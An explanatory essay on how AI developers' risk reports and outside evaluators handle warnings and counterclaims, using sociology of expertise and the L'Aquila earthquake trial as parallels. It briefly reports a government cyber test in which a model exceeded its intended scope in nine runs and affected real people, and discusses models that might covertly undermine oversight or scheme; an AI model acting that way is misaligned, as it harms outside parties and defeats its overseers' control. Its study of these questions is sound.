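# How official AI safety assessments respond to outside warnings and counterclaims

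## Who assesses AI risk, and who disputes the assessments

An official assessment of an AI system is a published judgement by a recognised body of how dangerous the system is. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, assess their own products. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government institutes also publish assessments, as do a few nonprofit and commercial evaluators to which developers give access. Most assessments concern catastrophic dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, AI systems that act against the people running them, and AI research that accelerates beyond anyone's control.

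Users, campaigners, academics in related fields, independent testers and the companies' own employees dispute these judgements. Some think the assessors understate the danger, and others think they exaggerate it. Officials' answers affect what the public believes about the risk, and can mislead people even when the challenger is wrong.

### From a threat to a rating

Developers publish two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with each new model and reports what tests found about its abilities and behaviour. A risk report is broader and gives the developer's argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic tried the format in October with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's models at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published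 in February, was the first under its current safety policy. It covered all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and examined safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months.

Anthropic went through the same steps for each of four threats in February. Take the threat of known chemical and biological weapons:

1. Staff describe a path to catastrophe. Here an individual or small group with few resources uses a model to get hold of such a weapon.
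2. They choose the models that matter: Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, and the older Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable of those with lighter protections.
3. They test what the models can do. Opus 4.6 showed high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, Sonnet 4 noticeably less.
4. They examine the safeguards. These include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model itself.
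5. They weigh all this and publish a rating in words, in this case "very low but not negligible".

For the fifth step, Anthropic considers both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Staff must judge whether a test score means "very low" risk, because no formula determines it, and they rarely have a fixed standard to judge by. SaferAI, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are policies that set out in advance how a company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and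 that many thresholds rested on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". These frameworks now have some legal weight in California, which requires large developers to publish them and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on the staff of the evaluator METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two competent groups can therefore read the same results and reach different ratings.

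Anthropic made its reasoning easier to inspect in the next edition. For misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument in eight numbered claims, a list of limitations, and a review of the argument by Claude, the family of models under assessment. The argument resembles a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. This format lets critics challenge a single claim. The obvious target is the first, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight covertly, because several later claims rely on Anthropic not having seen serious misconduct, which would be weak evidence if a model could hide it.

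Ratings also change when a company learns that it was wrong about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post, notes two ratings that got worse. The misalignment risk rating rose from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened retroactively after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed.

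### Institutes and evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute ran a test in 2026 that asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the test 43 times with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse off, a set-up that measures the model's own ability rather than the strength of its filters. The model had internet access, as was then standard in the institute's cyber tests. In nine runs it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its account on August 4, and Anthropic followed with an analysis in October.

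Such a test produces a public finding about a named model but does not certify that the model is safe. UK AISI wrote in an early statement on its methods that the science was too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the earlier institute grew out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI. She said the government wanted more research than companies and universities were providing on the large general-purpose models that products are built on.

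Evaluators outside government include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment.

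Outside assessors do different jobs. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations of a model, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that some third-party work serves more to supply expertise or staff that a developer lacks than to check its safety claims. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

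### Insider to one, outsider to another

An outsider here is someone who disputes an assessment without a formal role in making it. Being an outsider is a matter of degree, and METR is the best example.

METR, an organization outside Anthropic, has publicly disputed parts of the company's risk reports. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

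To a critic with no access, METR looks like part of the establishment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR's free model access is worth a great deal of money, that about 35 people cannot watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could act as a regulator does, but they do not show that any of its findings are wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome.

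Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. People in the field replied that it has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to judging models. Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for what experts say and do to distinguish their knowledge from that of people they regard as unqualified.

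### The challengers

Amateurs and users have the least standing. They see only the product or only the published documents, but they are numerous and use the systems in ways no tester planned. Some now criticise the whole arrangement. The newsletter of the Torchbearer Community relayed an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them.

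Watchdog groups such as SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an AI Safety Index, work mostly from public documents. SaferAI's scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure what companies have promised on paper, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score higher than a careful one with a vague policy.

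Experts from other fields bring standards that AI developers may never have had to meet. SaferAI took many of its criteria from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. Computer scientists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), as did a scholar at a nuclear disarmament centre, a professor who studies technology and brain development, and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. An obvious weakness of outside expertise is that someone who knows reactors well may misread a language model test.

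Unaccredited testers run their own experiments on publicly available models without an agreement with the developer. Established evaluators sometimes do the same. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels most of the listed evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership", and those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". Testers without an agreement can show what a released model does, but they cannot examine unreleased models, internal monitoring or the company's record of incidents.

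Current and former staff may know more than any evaluator, but the public often cannot check what they know. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, spent three years at OpenAI and told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees. She left in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Within a few years she was running METR, which other critics regard as too close to the companies.

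### Warnings, counterclaims and the four outcomes

Outsiders can challenge an official assessment with a warning that the risk is greater than assessed, or with a counterclaim that an official finding of danger or capability is wrong or exaggerated. The same person can do both, for instance by arguing that a company overstates the threat from biological weapons and understates the one from cyberattacks.

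Many criticisms are neither warnings nor counterclaims. METR judged the quality of the argument in the February report, and an argument can be too weak to support its conclusion even when the conclusion is true. SaferAI scores commitments, and Gyges's complaint is about independence. A company does not address any of these criticisms by repeating that the risk is low.

In a dispute about risk, both the critic's claim and the official reply can be right or wrong. Replies usually go wrong by overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion with more certainty than the evidence supports, in either direction. Suppose a developer has rated the risk that its model helps a novice make a chemical weapon as "low, with substantial uncertainty". A hobbyist then announces online that the model has given her working instructions for one, and the company's chemists check them.

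| | Measured reply | Overclaimed reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic right:** the instructions work | "The instructions work. We are blocking them and reviewing our rating." | "This was a one-off," before anyone has looked for other cases |
| **Critic wrong:** the instructions fail | "These instructions do not work. Our rating stays where it was." | "Our model cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon." |

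People tend to overlook the bottom right-hand cell. There, the hobbyist was wrong and the company's chemists were right about the instructions, but the public still came away with a false idea of what the company knew. Suppose the chemists had thought there was a 5% chance that the model could give a novice real help. The hobbyist's evidence turns out to be worthless, so the chemists' estimate is still 5%, but the public will take "cannot" to mean that the chance is zero.

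The chemists could justify a lower estimate by doing new work. Suppose they search hard for dangerous answers and find nothing, using a method that would find real help half the time if the model could give it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model can give such help falls from 5% to 0.025 divided by 0.975, or about 2.6%. That reduction comes entirely from the search, not from refuting the hobbyist.

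A developer that has shown a sceptic to be wrong about one test may then make the opposite error and claim more danger than its tests found.

Later events are a poor basis for judging the replies. Whether the critic was right depends on what the model can do, but the quality of the reply depends on what the company knew when it gave it. Saying "cannot" was unjustified even if no weapon ever appears, because a danger with a 5% probability usually doesn't materialize. A company that said "low, with substantial uncertainty" may have described its evidence fairly even if a weapon does appear. The hobbyist could also be wrong about her instructions and right that the model is dangerous.

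## How experts decide whose knowledge counts

Assessors cannot examine every challenge in depth, so they judge the people making the claims as well as the claims themselves, based on their training, employer, field and reputation. For example, someone has to decide that a hobbyist deserves an answer before a company's chemists check her instructions. Sociologists have studied these judgments since the 1980s, mostly in sciences older than AI.

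### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to shared norms such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars had given up, because every proposed feature was also found outside science or was missing from parts of it. Yet people still drew the line every day, for example when schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, or when the US National Science Foundation funded physicists but not psychics.

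Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, therefore asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it. His answer was that they describe science to the public by whichever of its characteristics make a rival look unscientific. He called this boundary-work and found three uses for it:

- **Extending authority.** The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money and a place in the curriculum for science. Against the churches, he described science as practical and tied to observation. Against engineers, who had their own claim to be practical, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake.
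- **Excluding rivals.** Experts label competitors who also claim to be scientists as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur".
- **Protecting autonomy.** In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was a very small part of the leak. The same panel reminded legislators that America's technological lead rested on that research.

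Gieryn's example of exclusion is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a faculty such as benevolence or wit, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. They claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. The public regarded George Combe, their leading advocate in the city, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820.

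Combe's opponents, the city's anatomists and the philosopher William Hamilton, argued that his religious and political ambitions had spoiled his judgement. Combe replied that science could settle religious questions too. They also attacked his methods. Hamilton ran experiments to test Combe's claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, and found the opposite. Combe responded that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so exact measurements were unnecessary. The two sides also disagreed about who could judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

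Edinburgh's institutions excluded George Combe and other phrenologists. The university refused Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts refused phrenologists the use of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their work. Physiological psychologists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but did not accept Combe as a colleague.

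Combe was wrong about skulls, but only the attack on his methods gave evidence of that. Hamilton's measurements would have counted against phrenology whoever had made them. Combe's ambitions and his lack of anatomist allies were grounds for suspicion, but they would have been the same if he had been right. Gieryn does not accuse the anatomists of bad faith. They had reputations to protect and may have feared that the churches would blame all scientists for Combe's intrusions into religion, but they could still sincerely believe what they said about science.

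Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), examines what happens after claims leave the laboratory. People in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms usually cannot check a scientific claim, so they rely on what he calls cultural maps, shared ideas of where science ends and nonsense begins. A minister reading an AI company's risk report is in the same position. Gieryn studied disputes ranging from phrenology to cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. This does not make all claims equally good, because people can still test particular ones, such as whether men have larger cerebellums.

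### Science advice to governments

Officials who take scientific advice must also draw a line between science and policy. In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, Sheila Jasanoff (1987), who studies science advice, examines how that line shifts under pressure. She describes how participants in American rule-making take apart the scientific case for a regulation and expose its weak points. Regulators must then assemble a plausible scientific rationale, because the legitimacy of their decision depends on it. This gives them a strong reason to make the evidence sound firmer than it looked during the dispute.

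Jasanoff's book *The Fifth Branch* went further. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she sums up its argument that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give advice, rather than working from one fixed beforehand. Where the boundary falls matters to outsiders, because a citizen without credentials has little standing on a question that officials class as scientific but as much as anyone on a question of policy. When Anthropic rates a risk "very low", its staff judge both how likely the harm is, which is a scientific question, and whether that likelihood is small enough to call "very low", which is a policy question. A critic needs technical knowledge to dispute the first judgment but not the second.

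Lemos and Kirchhoff, in *Boundary Organizations*, note that a strict separation protected science from fraud and pseudoscience but worked less well once governments wanted scientists to help design solutions. On many questions of risk, advisers also have no settled knowledge to protect. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, writes that risk assessments typically have no single outcome that everyone accepts as correct.

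### Seventeen earthquake scientists

Most studies of boundary-work rely on speeches and documents. *Stigma in science* (Joffe, Rossetto and colleagues, 2018) instead draws on interviews with working scientists about a discredited topic, earthquake prediction. The team invited 24 earthquake scientists, found through web searches and participants' suggestions, and interviewed 17 of them for an average of 41 minutes. Of the 17, 15 were men and 16 worked in the United Kingdom. The interviews took place between April and July 2012, while an Italian court was trying scientists over their advice before the L'Aquila earthquake.

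The researchers read the transcripts and listed recurring ideas, or codes. Two people independently applied the codes to four randomly chosen interviews, and the team refined the list by comparing the results. They then double-coded another four. Agreement averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After coding all the interviews, the team counted how many contained each code and grouped related codes into three themes: prediction is impossible, harmful, and stigmatised.

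The vast majority said outright that prediction is impossible. They used "prediction" to mean a statement that an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain place at a certain time. They contrasted it with forecasting, which gives probabilities over long periods and which they considered sound science. All but two blamed the limits of present knowledge, data or tools, and most added that the physical system is too complex or chaotic. About a third said prediction might be possible, though most of them meant only that they would not rule out a great future advance.

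Many also thought that attempts at prediction do harm. Nearly all said that sturdier buildings matter more and worried that prediction distracts from them. About half feared needless panic. Several mentioned that false alarms might teach people to ignore a real warning.

The interviews became more emotional when the scientists talked about their colleagues. When asked about prediction, many began by saying they had nothing to do with it. They described the word as "dirty" or "loaded". One said an interest in prediction "just looks bad" on a CV, and another said people would think anyone who announced a coming earthquake was "a bit of a nut".

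Only one participant thought prediction was a strong immediate prospect. This scientist claimed to have a working method and described ridicule and violent opposition from colleagues. The participant said that the scientists who review grant applications disliked the idea, and that this kept the participant from getting the money to test it.

Joffe and colleagues explain how such exclusion can reinforce itself. Researchers on a stigmatised topic lose funding, so their work gets worse, which confirms the stigma. Geologists derided Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades, though it is now the basis of plate tectonics. But exclusion can also save a field's resources. Seismologists spent heavily on earthquake prediction in the 1970s, with little to show for it. Once they had good grounds for giving up, stigma may have helped that conclusion spread faster and left more money for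 promising work.

The dissenter's story is consistent with reviewers suppressing a good idea or turning down a bad one, since the rejection letters would be the same in both cases. Only a test of the method could show which happened.

The interviewees were seventeen volunteers, nearly all based in a country with few damaging earthquakes, so they cannot represent seismologists as a whole. Most had worked in or studied highly seismic regions, but scientists who advise the public in Japan or California might answer differently. The trial may also have made participants more guarded. The interviews show how scientists talk about prediction, but the evidence of how exclusion affects a career comes mainly from one person.

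Joffe and colleagues' most important suggestion for official assessors is that when scientists set out to discredit a maverick in public, people may come to see only two positions, that there will be an earthquake or that there will not. A scientist who calls the risk modest then seems to be promising that nothing will happen. The interviews could not test this, because they included no members of the public.

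### Can anyone identify the real experts?

Gieryn described how experts draw lines without saying where the lines ought to go. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans thought their field had avoided that question for too long. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they accepted that people without credentials sometimes know things that officials need. But they argued that if anyone may claim expertise, there is no limit to who should participate in technical decisions. They called this the Problem of Extension. They responded by treating expertise as something real that people gain through experience, whether or not others recognise it.

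They distinguished people with no expertise in a subject from people with one of two useful kinds, neither of which requires a degree. Someone with *interactional* expertise has learned enough to hold an interesting conversation with specialists, as a sociologist may after long fieldwork among physicists. Someone with *contributory* expertise can add to the specialists' work.

Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills where the farmers' sheep grazed. The farmers knew how hill sheep live and how rainwater moves across the fells, and they had farmed for decades beside a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers had contributory expertise, which in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists. The scientists were reluctant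 to take the farmers' advice. To benefit from it, they only had to learn enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers were telling them, without giving up their own knowledge.

Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more technical authority than other citizens on questions outside their specialism. By this standard, a celebrated physicist's opinion on whether a chatbot could help a novice make a chemical weapon deserves no special weight. But a hobbyist who has spent a year getting past chatbots' safeguards may deserve special attention on whether those safeguards work.

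Other scholars objected that people can tell who the real experts were only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans replied that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so governments have to choose experts while the outcome is still in doubt. That is a fair answer, but a larger gap in their theory is that it helps identify experts within an accepted field and gives very little guidance on which fields to accept. They exclude astrology because of its content, and when pressed they appeal to the customs of Western science and to the kind of society they like.

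Some critics doubt that the study of catastrophic AI risk is a body of knowledge at all, and people who work in it admit that they lack settled ways to measure some of the dangers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, uses job advertisements to study what AI safety expertise is, looking at how organisations describe suitable candidates when so much about the work is undetermined. It concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments trade people and ideas, and it treats the ambiguities of AI safety as productive.

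Collins and Evans suggest that people who cannot judge the science can still assess a claim by asking whether it is consistent, whether the person making it has been unreliable before, and whether it looks too self-serving. These questions apply to an AI company as well as to its critics.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, drew a curve of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the production of knowledge about it. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know its weak points. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use what others have found out about it. It is highest among people who distrust the institutions involved or favour a different technology.

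Collins and Evans describe a similar pattern in physics and offer two explanations. One is that scientists at the centre of a dispute constantly hear their opponents' arguments, while everyone else learns about it from summaries that leave out most of the doubts. The other is that people who apply the findings have to make yes-or-no decisions and have little use for small uncertainties.

In an AI company, the staff who run the tests are the producers of knowledge. Executives, press officers and government ministers mostly work from summaries. Suppose a tester writes that a model gave no dangerous help in 200 attempts, but that a more skilled attacker might have got further. That caveat may be lost by the time a spokesperson answers a critic, so the spokesperson may sound more certain than the tester without lying.

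The trough is a rough pattern. Being close to the work also has drawbacks, because a tester who knows every weakness in the evidence depends on the company for a salary. The hostile critics at the far end of the curve may doubt the evidence because they dislike the company, without knowing where the evidence is weak.

### Lines around AI risk

Two research communities study the harms of AI, and each has reasons for discounting the other. AI safety researchers focus on powerful systems that might deceive people or escape their control, and on threats to human survival. AI ethics researchers focus on existing harms, such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) describes the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers say that talk of unlikely catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI is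 hurting now. The complaint against ethics researchers is that engineers cannot turn demands for "justice" into changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the gap. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by their vocabulary, and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. This separation need not mean hostility, since researchers tend to work with people who share their interests. The communities also overlap more than the 83% figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

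Critics of AI safety often cite its distinctive culture against it. Roytburg and Miller trace that culture to philosophers of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members have their own web forums, career advisers, forecasting projects and prize competitions, and many now work in AI companies and policy organisations. None of this makes their warnings false, but agreement among researchers who learned the subject from the same forum should carry less weight, because their opinions are not independent.

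People in the safety community can also limit whose knowledge counts by pointing out how little their critics have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the question of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The participants least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

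People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find its arguments weak, so the survey cannot show that reading more would make sceptics worry more. A person can also think hard about whether an AI system would resist being switched off and not know the technical term for it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. Those researchers knew somewhat less than the other respondents about standard machine learning, so each side could use the survey to call the other unqualified.

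A much larger survey seems to put the safety community on the fringe. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% named misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues called the result a "corrective" to a focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

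Answers to the question don't justify such a strong conclusion, because someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still worry more about criminals. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a survey in the same series for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The first criticism is more serious. The answers from 2024 are also dated, since respondents had not seen any of the systems that companies are now assessing.

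Outside academic papers, people draw these lines with single words. Field mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate. Each common label lets the speaker skip a question:

| Label | What the speaker suggests | What the speaker has not argued |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" | The warning comes from temperament or group loyalty | That the evidence for a high risk is weak |
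| "Accelerationist" | The critic wants rapid progress at any cost | That the danger the critic disputes is real |
| "Hype" | Talk of powerful AI serves to sell products or raise money | That the system lacks the ability in question |
| "Speculative" | Nobody has seen this harm happen | That the harm is unlikely |
| "Distraction" | The warning takes attention from present victims | That the warning is false |
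| "Hasn't read the literature" | The critic is not qualified to judge | That the objection is mistaken |

A label can also summarise work that someone has done. A tester who finds that a product cannot do what its advertisement promised has good grounds for calling the advertisement hype. In the 2024 survey, 5.1% of researchers named hype as their greatest worry, a larger share than named existential risk. Sceptics use the word for both sales pitches and warnings, so they may dismiss a developer's report of a dangerous ability in its own model as advertising.

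## How rebutting an amateur became an all-clear at L'Aquila

In the spring of 2009, Italian officials rejected an amateur's earthquake predictions and told the people of L'Aquila, a city in the central Apennines, that they had nothing to fear. The officials were right to reject the predictions, but within a week an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city. Relatives of some of the dead said the victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Italian courts spent years deciding who was responsible, and scholars still disagree about what went wrong.

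### Tremors and radon

A swarm, or series of small earthquakes, began to shake the area around L'Aquila in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives a prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. Residents had reason to worry, because earthquakes had largely destroyed the city in 1461 and 1703. By local custom, families went outside after a strong tremor and spent the night in a square or in their cars.

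Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that escapes from rock. He had built four detectors himself. Tiny cracks form as a fault begins to slip, exposing more rock to air and water, so more radon may come out. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, reports that Giuliani saw large radon anomalies before a fatal earthquake in 2002 but could not tell where it would strike, and it struck 200 km away. Radon levels also change with rainfall and air pressure, so a Californian forecaster quoted in Scientific American's *Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake* thought the method gave far too many false alarms to be useful.

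Giuliani's forecasts spread by word of mouth and through the media, and some people left their towns. At least two were false alarms. On 29 March he told the authorities that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near Sulmona, a town to the south-east. The earthquake struck L'Aquila eight days later, so acting on his forecast would have meant evacuating the wrong town. Newspapers later called him the man who had predicted the disaster, but Thomas Jordan, the seismologist who chaired the international commission that Italy set up afterwards, found no hard evidence that Giuliani had given anyone a valid prediction of the main shock (*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, 2013).

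In February, government scientists answered Giuliani by pointing out that nobody had a validated method of prediction, that swarms were common in the region, and that a larger earthquake remained improbable. Jordan considers this answer technically correct. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, said in a phone call on 12 March that he would report Giuliani for causing alarm. The police recorded the call, and l'Unità (2010) published it. According to Giuliani, officials reported him on 30 March and forbade him to make public statements.

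### A meeting to reassure the public

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude-4.1 shock hit that afternoon. Bertolaso phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor in charge of civil protection, and told her that her staff must never make such an announcement. He then said he was sending Italy's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila to shut up "any imbecile" and calm people's worries.

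Bertolaso also told her the experts would say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they would release energy and the harmful shock would never come. He was planning a false reassurance in the same call in which he had condemned another. He described the meeting as a media operation. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the trial papers, and the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano printed a long transcript.

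The experts belonged to or advised the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisory body on disasters. They met in L'Aquila for an hour, starting at 6.30 p.m. on 31 March. Six scientists attended, along with Bertolaso's deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was a hydraulic engineer, and about a dozen local officials and other non-scientists.

Mauro Dolce, who ran the department's seismic risk office, spoke first and complained that unfounded rumours were causing panic. A regional official replied that the police had identified the people responsible. Nobody asked the official about emergency plans. Stati later asked whether she and the mayor should pay attention to the people raising the alarm. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist chairing the meeting, answered that no instrument could predict earthquakes and that the commission should not waste time on the subject. He added that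 L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later, and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning.

### Who said there was "no danger"

De Bernardinis said there was "no danger" and suggested a glass of wine in an interview recorded before the commission's meeting, which a local television station broadcast that evening. *Scientist Citizens* (Pietrucci and Ceccarelli, 2019) establishes this sequence from the trial transcripts. He also spoke at a press conference after the meeting. The surviving video of it has almost no sound, but witnesses testified that he gave essentially the same message there. Two other accounts misplace the statement. *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) has him announcing the commission's conclusions on live television after the meeting and telling viewers to go home and have a glass of wine, while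 Jordan places the "no danger" statement at a press conference before the meeting.

| When | Who | What he said, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting, on television | De Bernardinis | There is no danger. Scientists keep confirming that the situation is favourable, because energy is discharging continuously. |
| At the meeting, as minuted | Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute | A shock like that of 1703 is unlikely soon but cannot be ruled out. |
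| At the meeting, as minuted | Claudio Eva, geophysicist | This is a seismic area, so nobody can say there will be no earthquakes. |
| At the meeting, as minuted | Giulio Selvaggi, head of the national earthquake centre | Small shocks preceded some recent earthquakes, but many swarms ended without a strong one. |
| At the meeting, as minuted | Barberi | There is no reason to regard a series of small shocks as a precursor of a strong one. |
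| After the meeting, to the press | De Bernardinis | The swarm may last some time, but we do not expect the shocks to get stronger. |

De Bernardinis therefore could not have been summarising the meeting when he gave the interview. His message matched what Bertolaso had told Stati the evening before. De Bernardinis said in court that he had trusted the experts and that none of them had told him anything different. Selvaggi and Eva both testified that they strongly rejected the idea about energy.

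The scientists had chances to correct it. A department employee, Lorella Salvatori, took notes at the meeting. According to her draft, Barberi said he had heard Bertolaso tell the press that frequent shocks disperse energy and make a strong one less likely, and he asked his colleagues what they thought. The official minutes omit this question. Nobody answered it directly. Barberi later told the court that he had meant it somewhat ironically, but Stati left believing the experts had endorsed the idea. According to the draft, she ended the meeting by thanking them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public, and nobody objected. Barberi then sat beside De Bernardinis at the press conference, with Dolce and a third scientist, Gian Michele Calvi, in the room. Boschi, Eva and Selvaggi were not there. The participants signed the official minutes only on 6 April, after the earthquake.

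One of the statements in the minutes was too strong. In Jordan's English version, Barberi concluded that small shocks were not a "sure predictor" of a strong one, which Jordan calls correct though incomplete. The Italian text lacks the word "sure", and without it the sentence conflicts with the record of past earthquakes and with what Selvaggi had told the same meeting. Grandori and Guagenti (2009), two retired professors from the Polytechnic of Milan, point out in *Prevedere i terremoti* that seismologists do regard foreshocks as a real precursor, though one with a very high rate of false alarms. Boschi and Eva hedged their statements, but Barberi did not. Alexander finds the minutes categorical, while Pietrucci and Ceccarelli find them mostly hedged.

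### Why small shocks do not use up a large one

Earthquakes do release energy stored in strained rock, as the claim about energy assumes, but small ones release very little of it. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,800 times as much as one of magnitude 4. Even Bertolaso's hundred shocks of magnitude 4 would have released less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that followed, and L'Aquila had had far fewer than a hundred shocks of that size.

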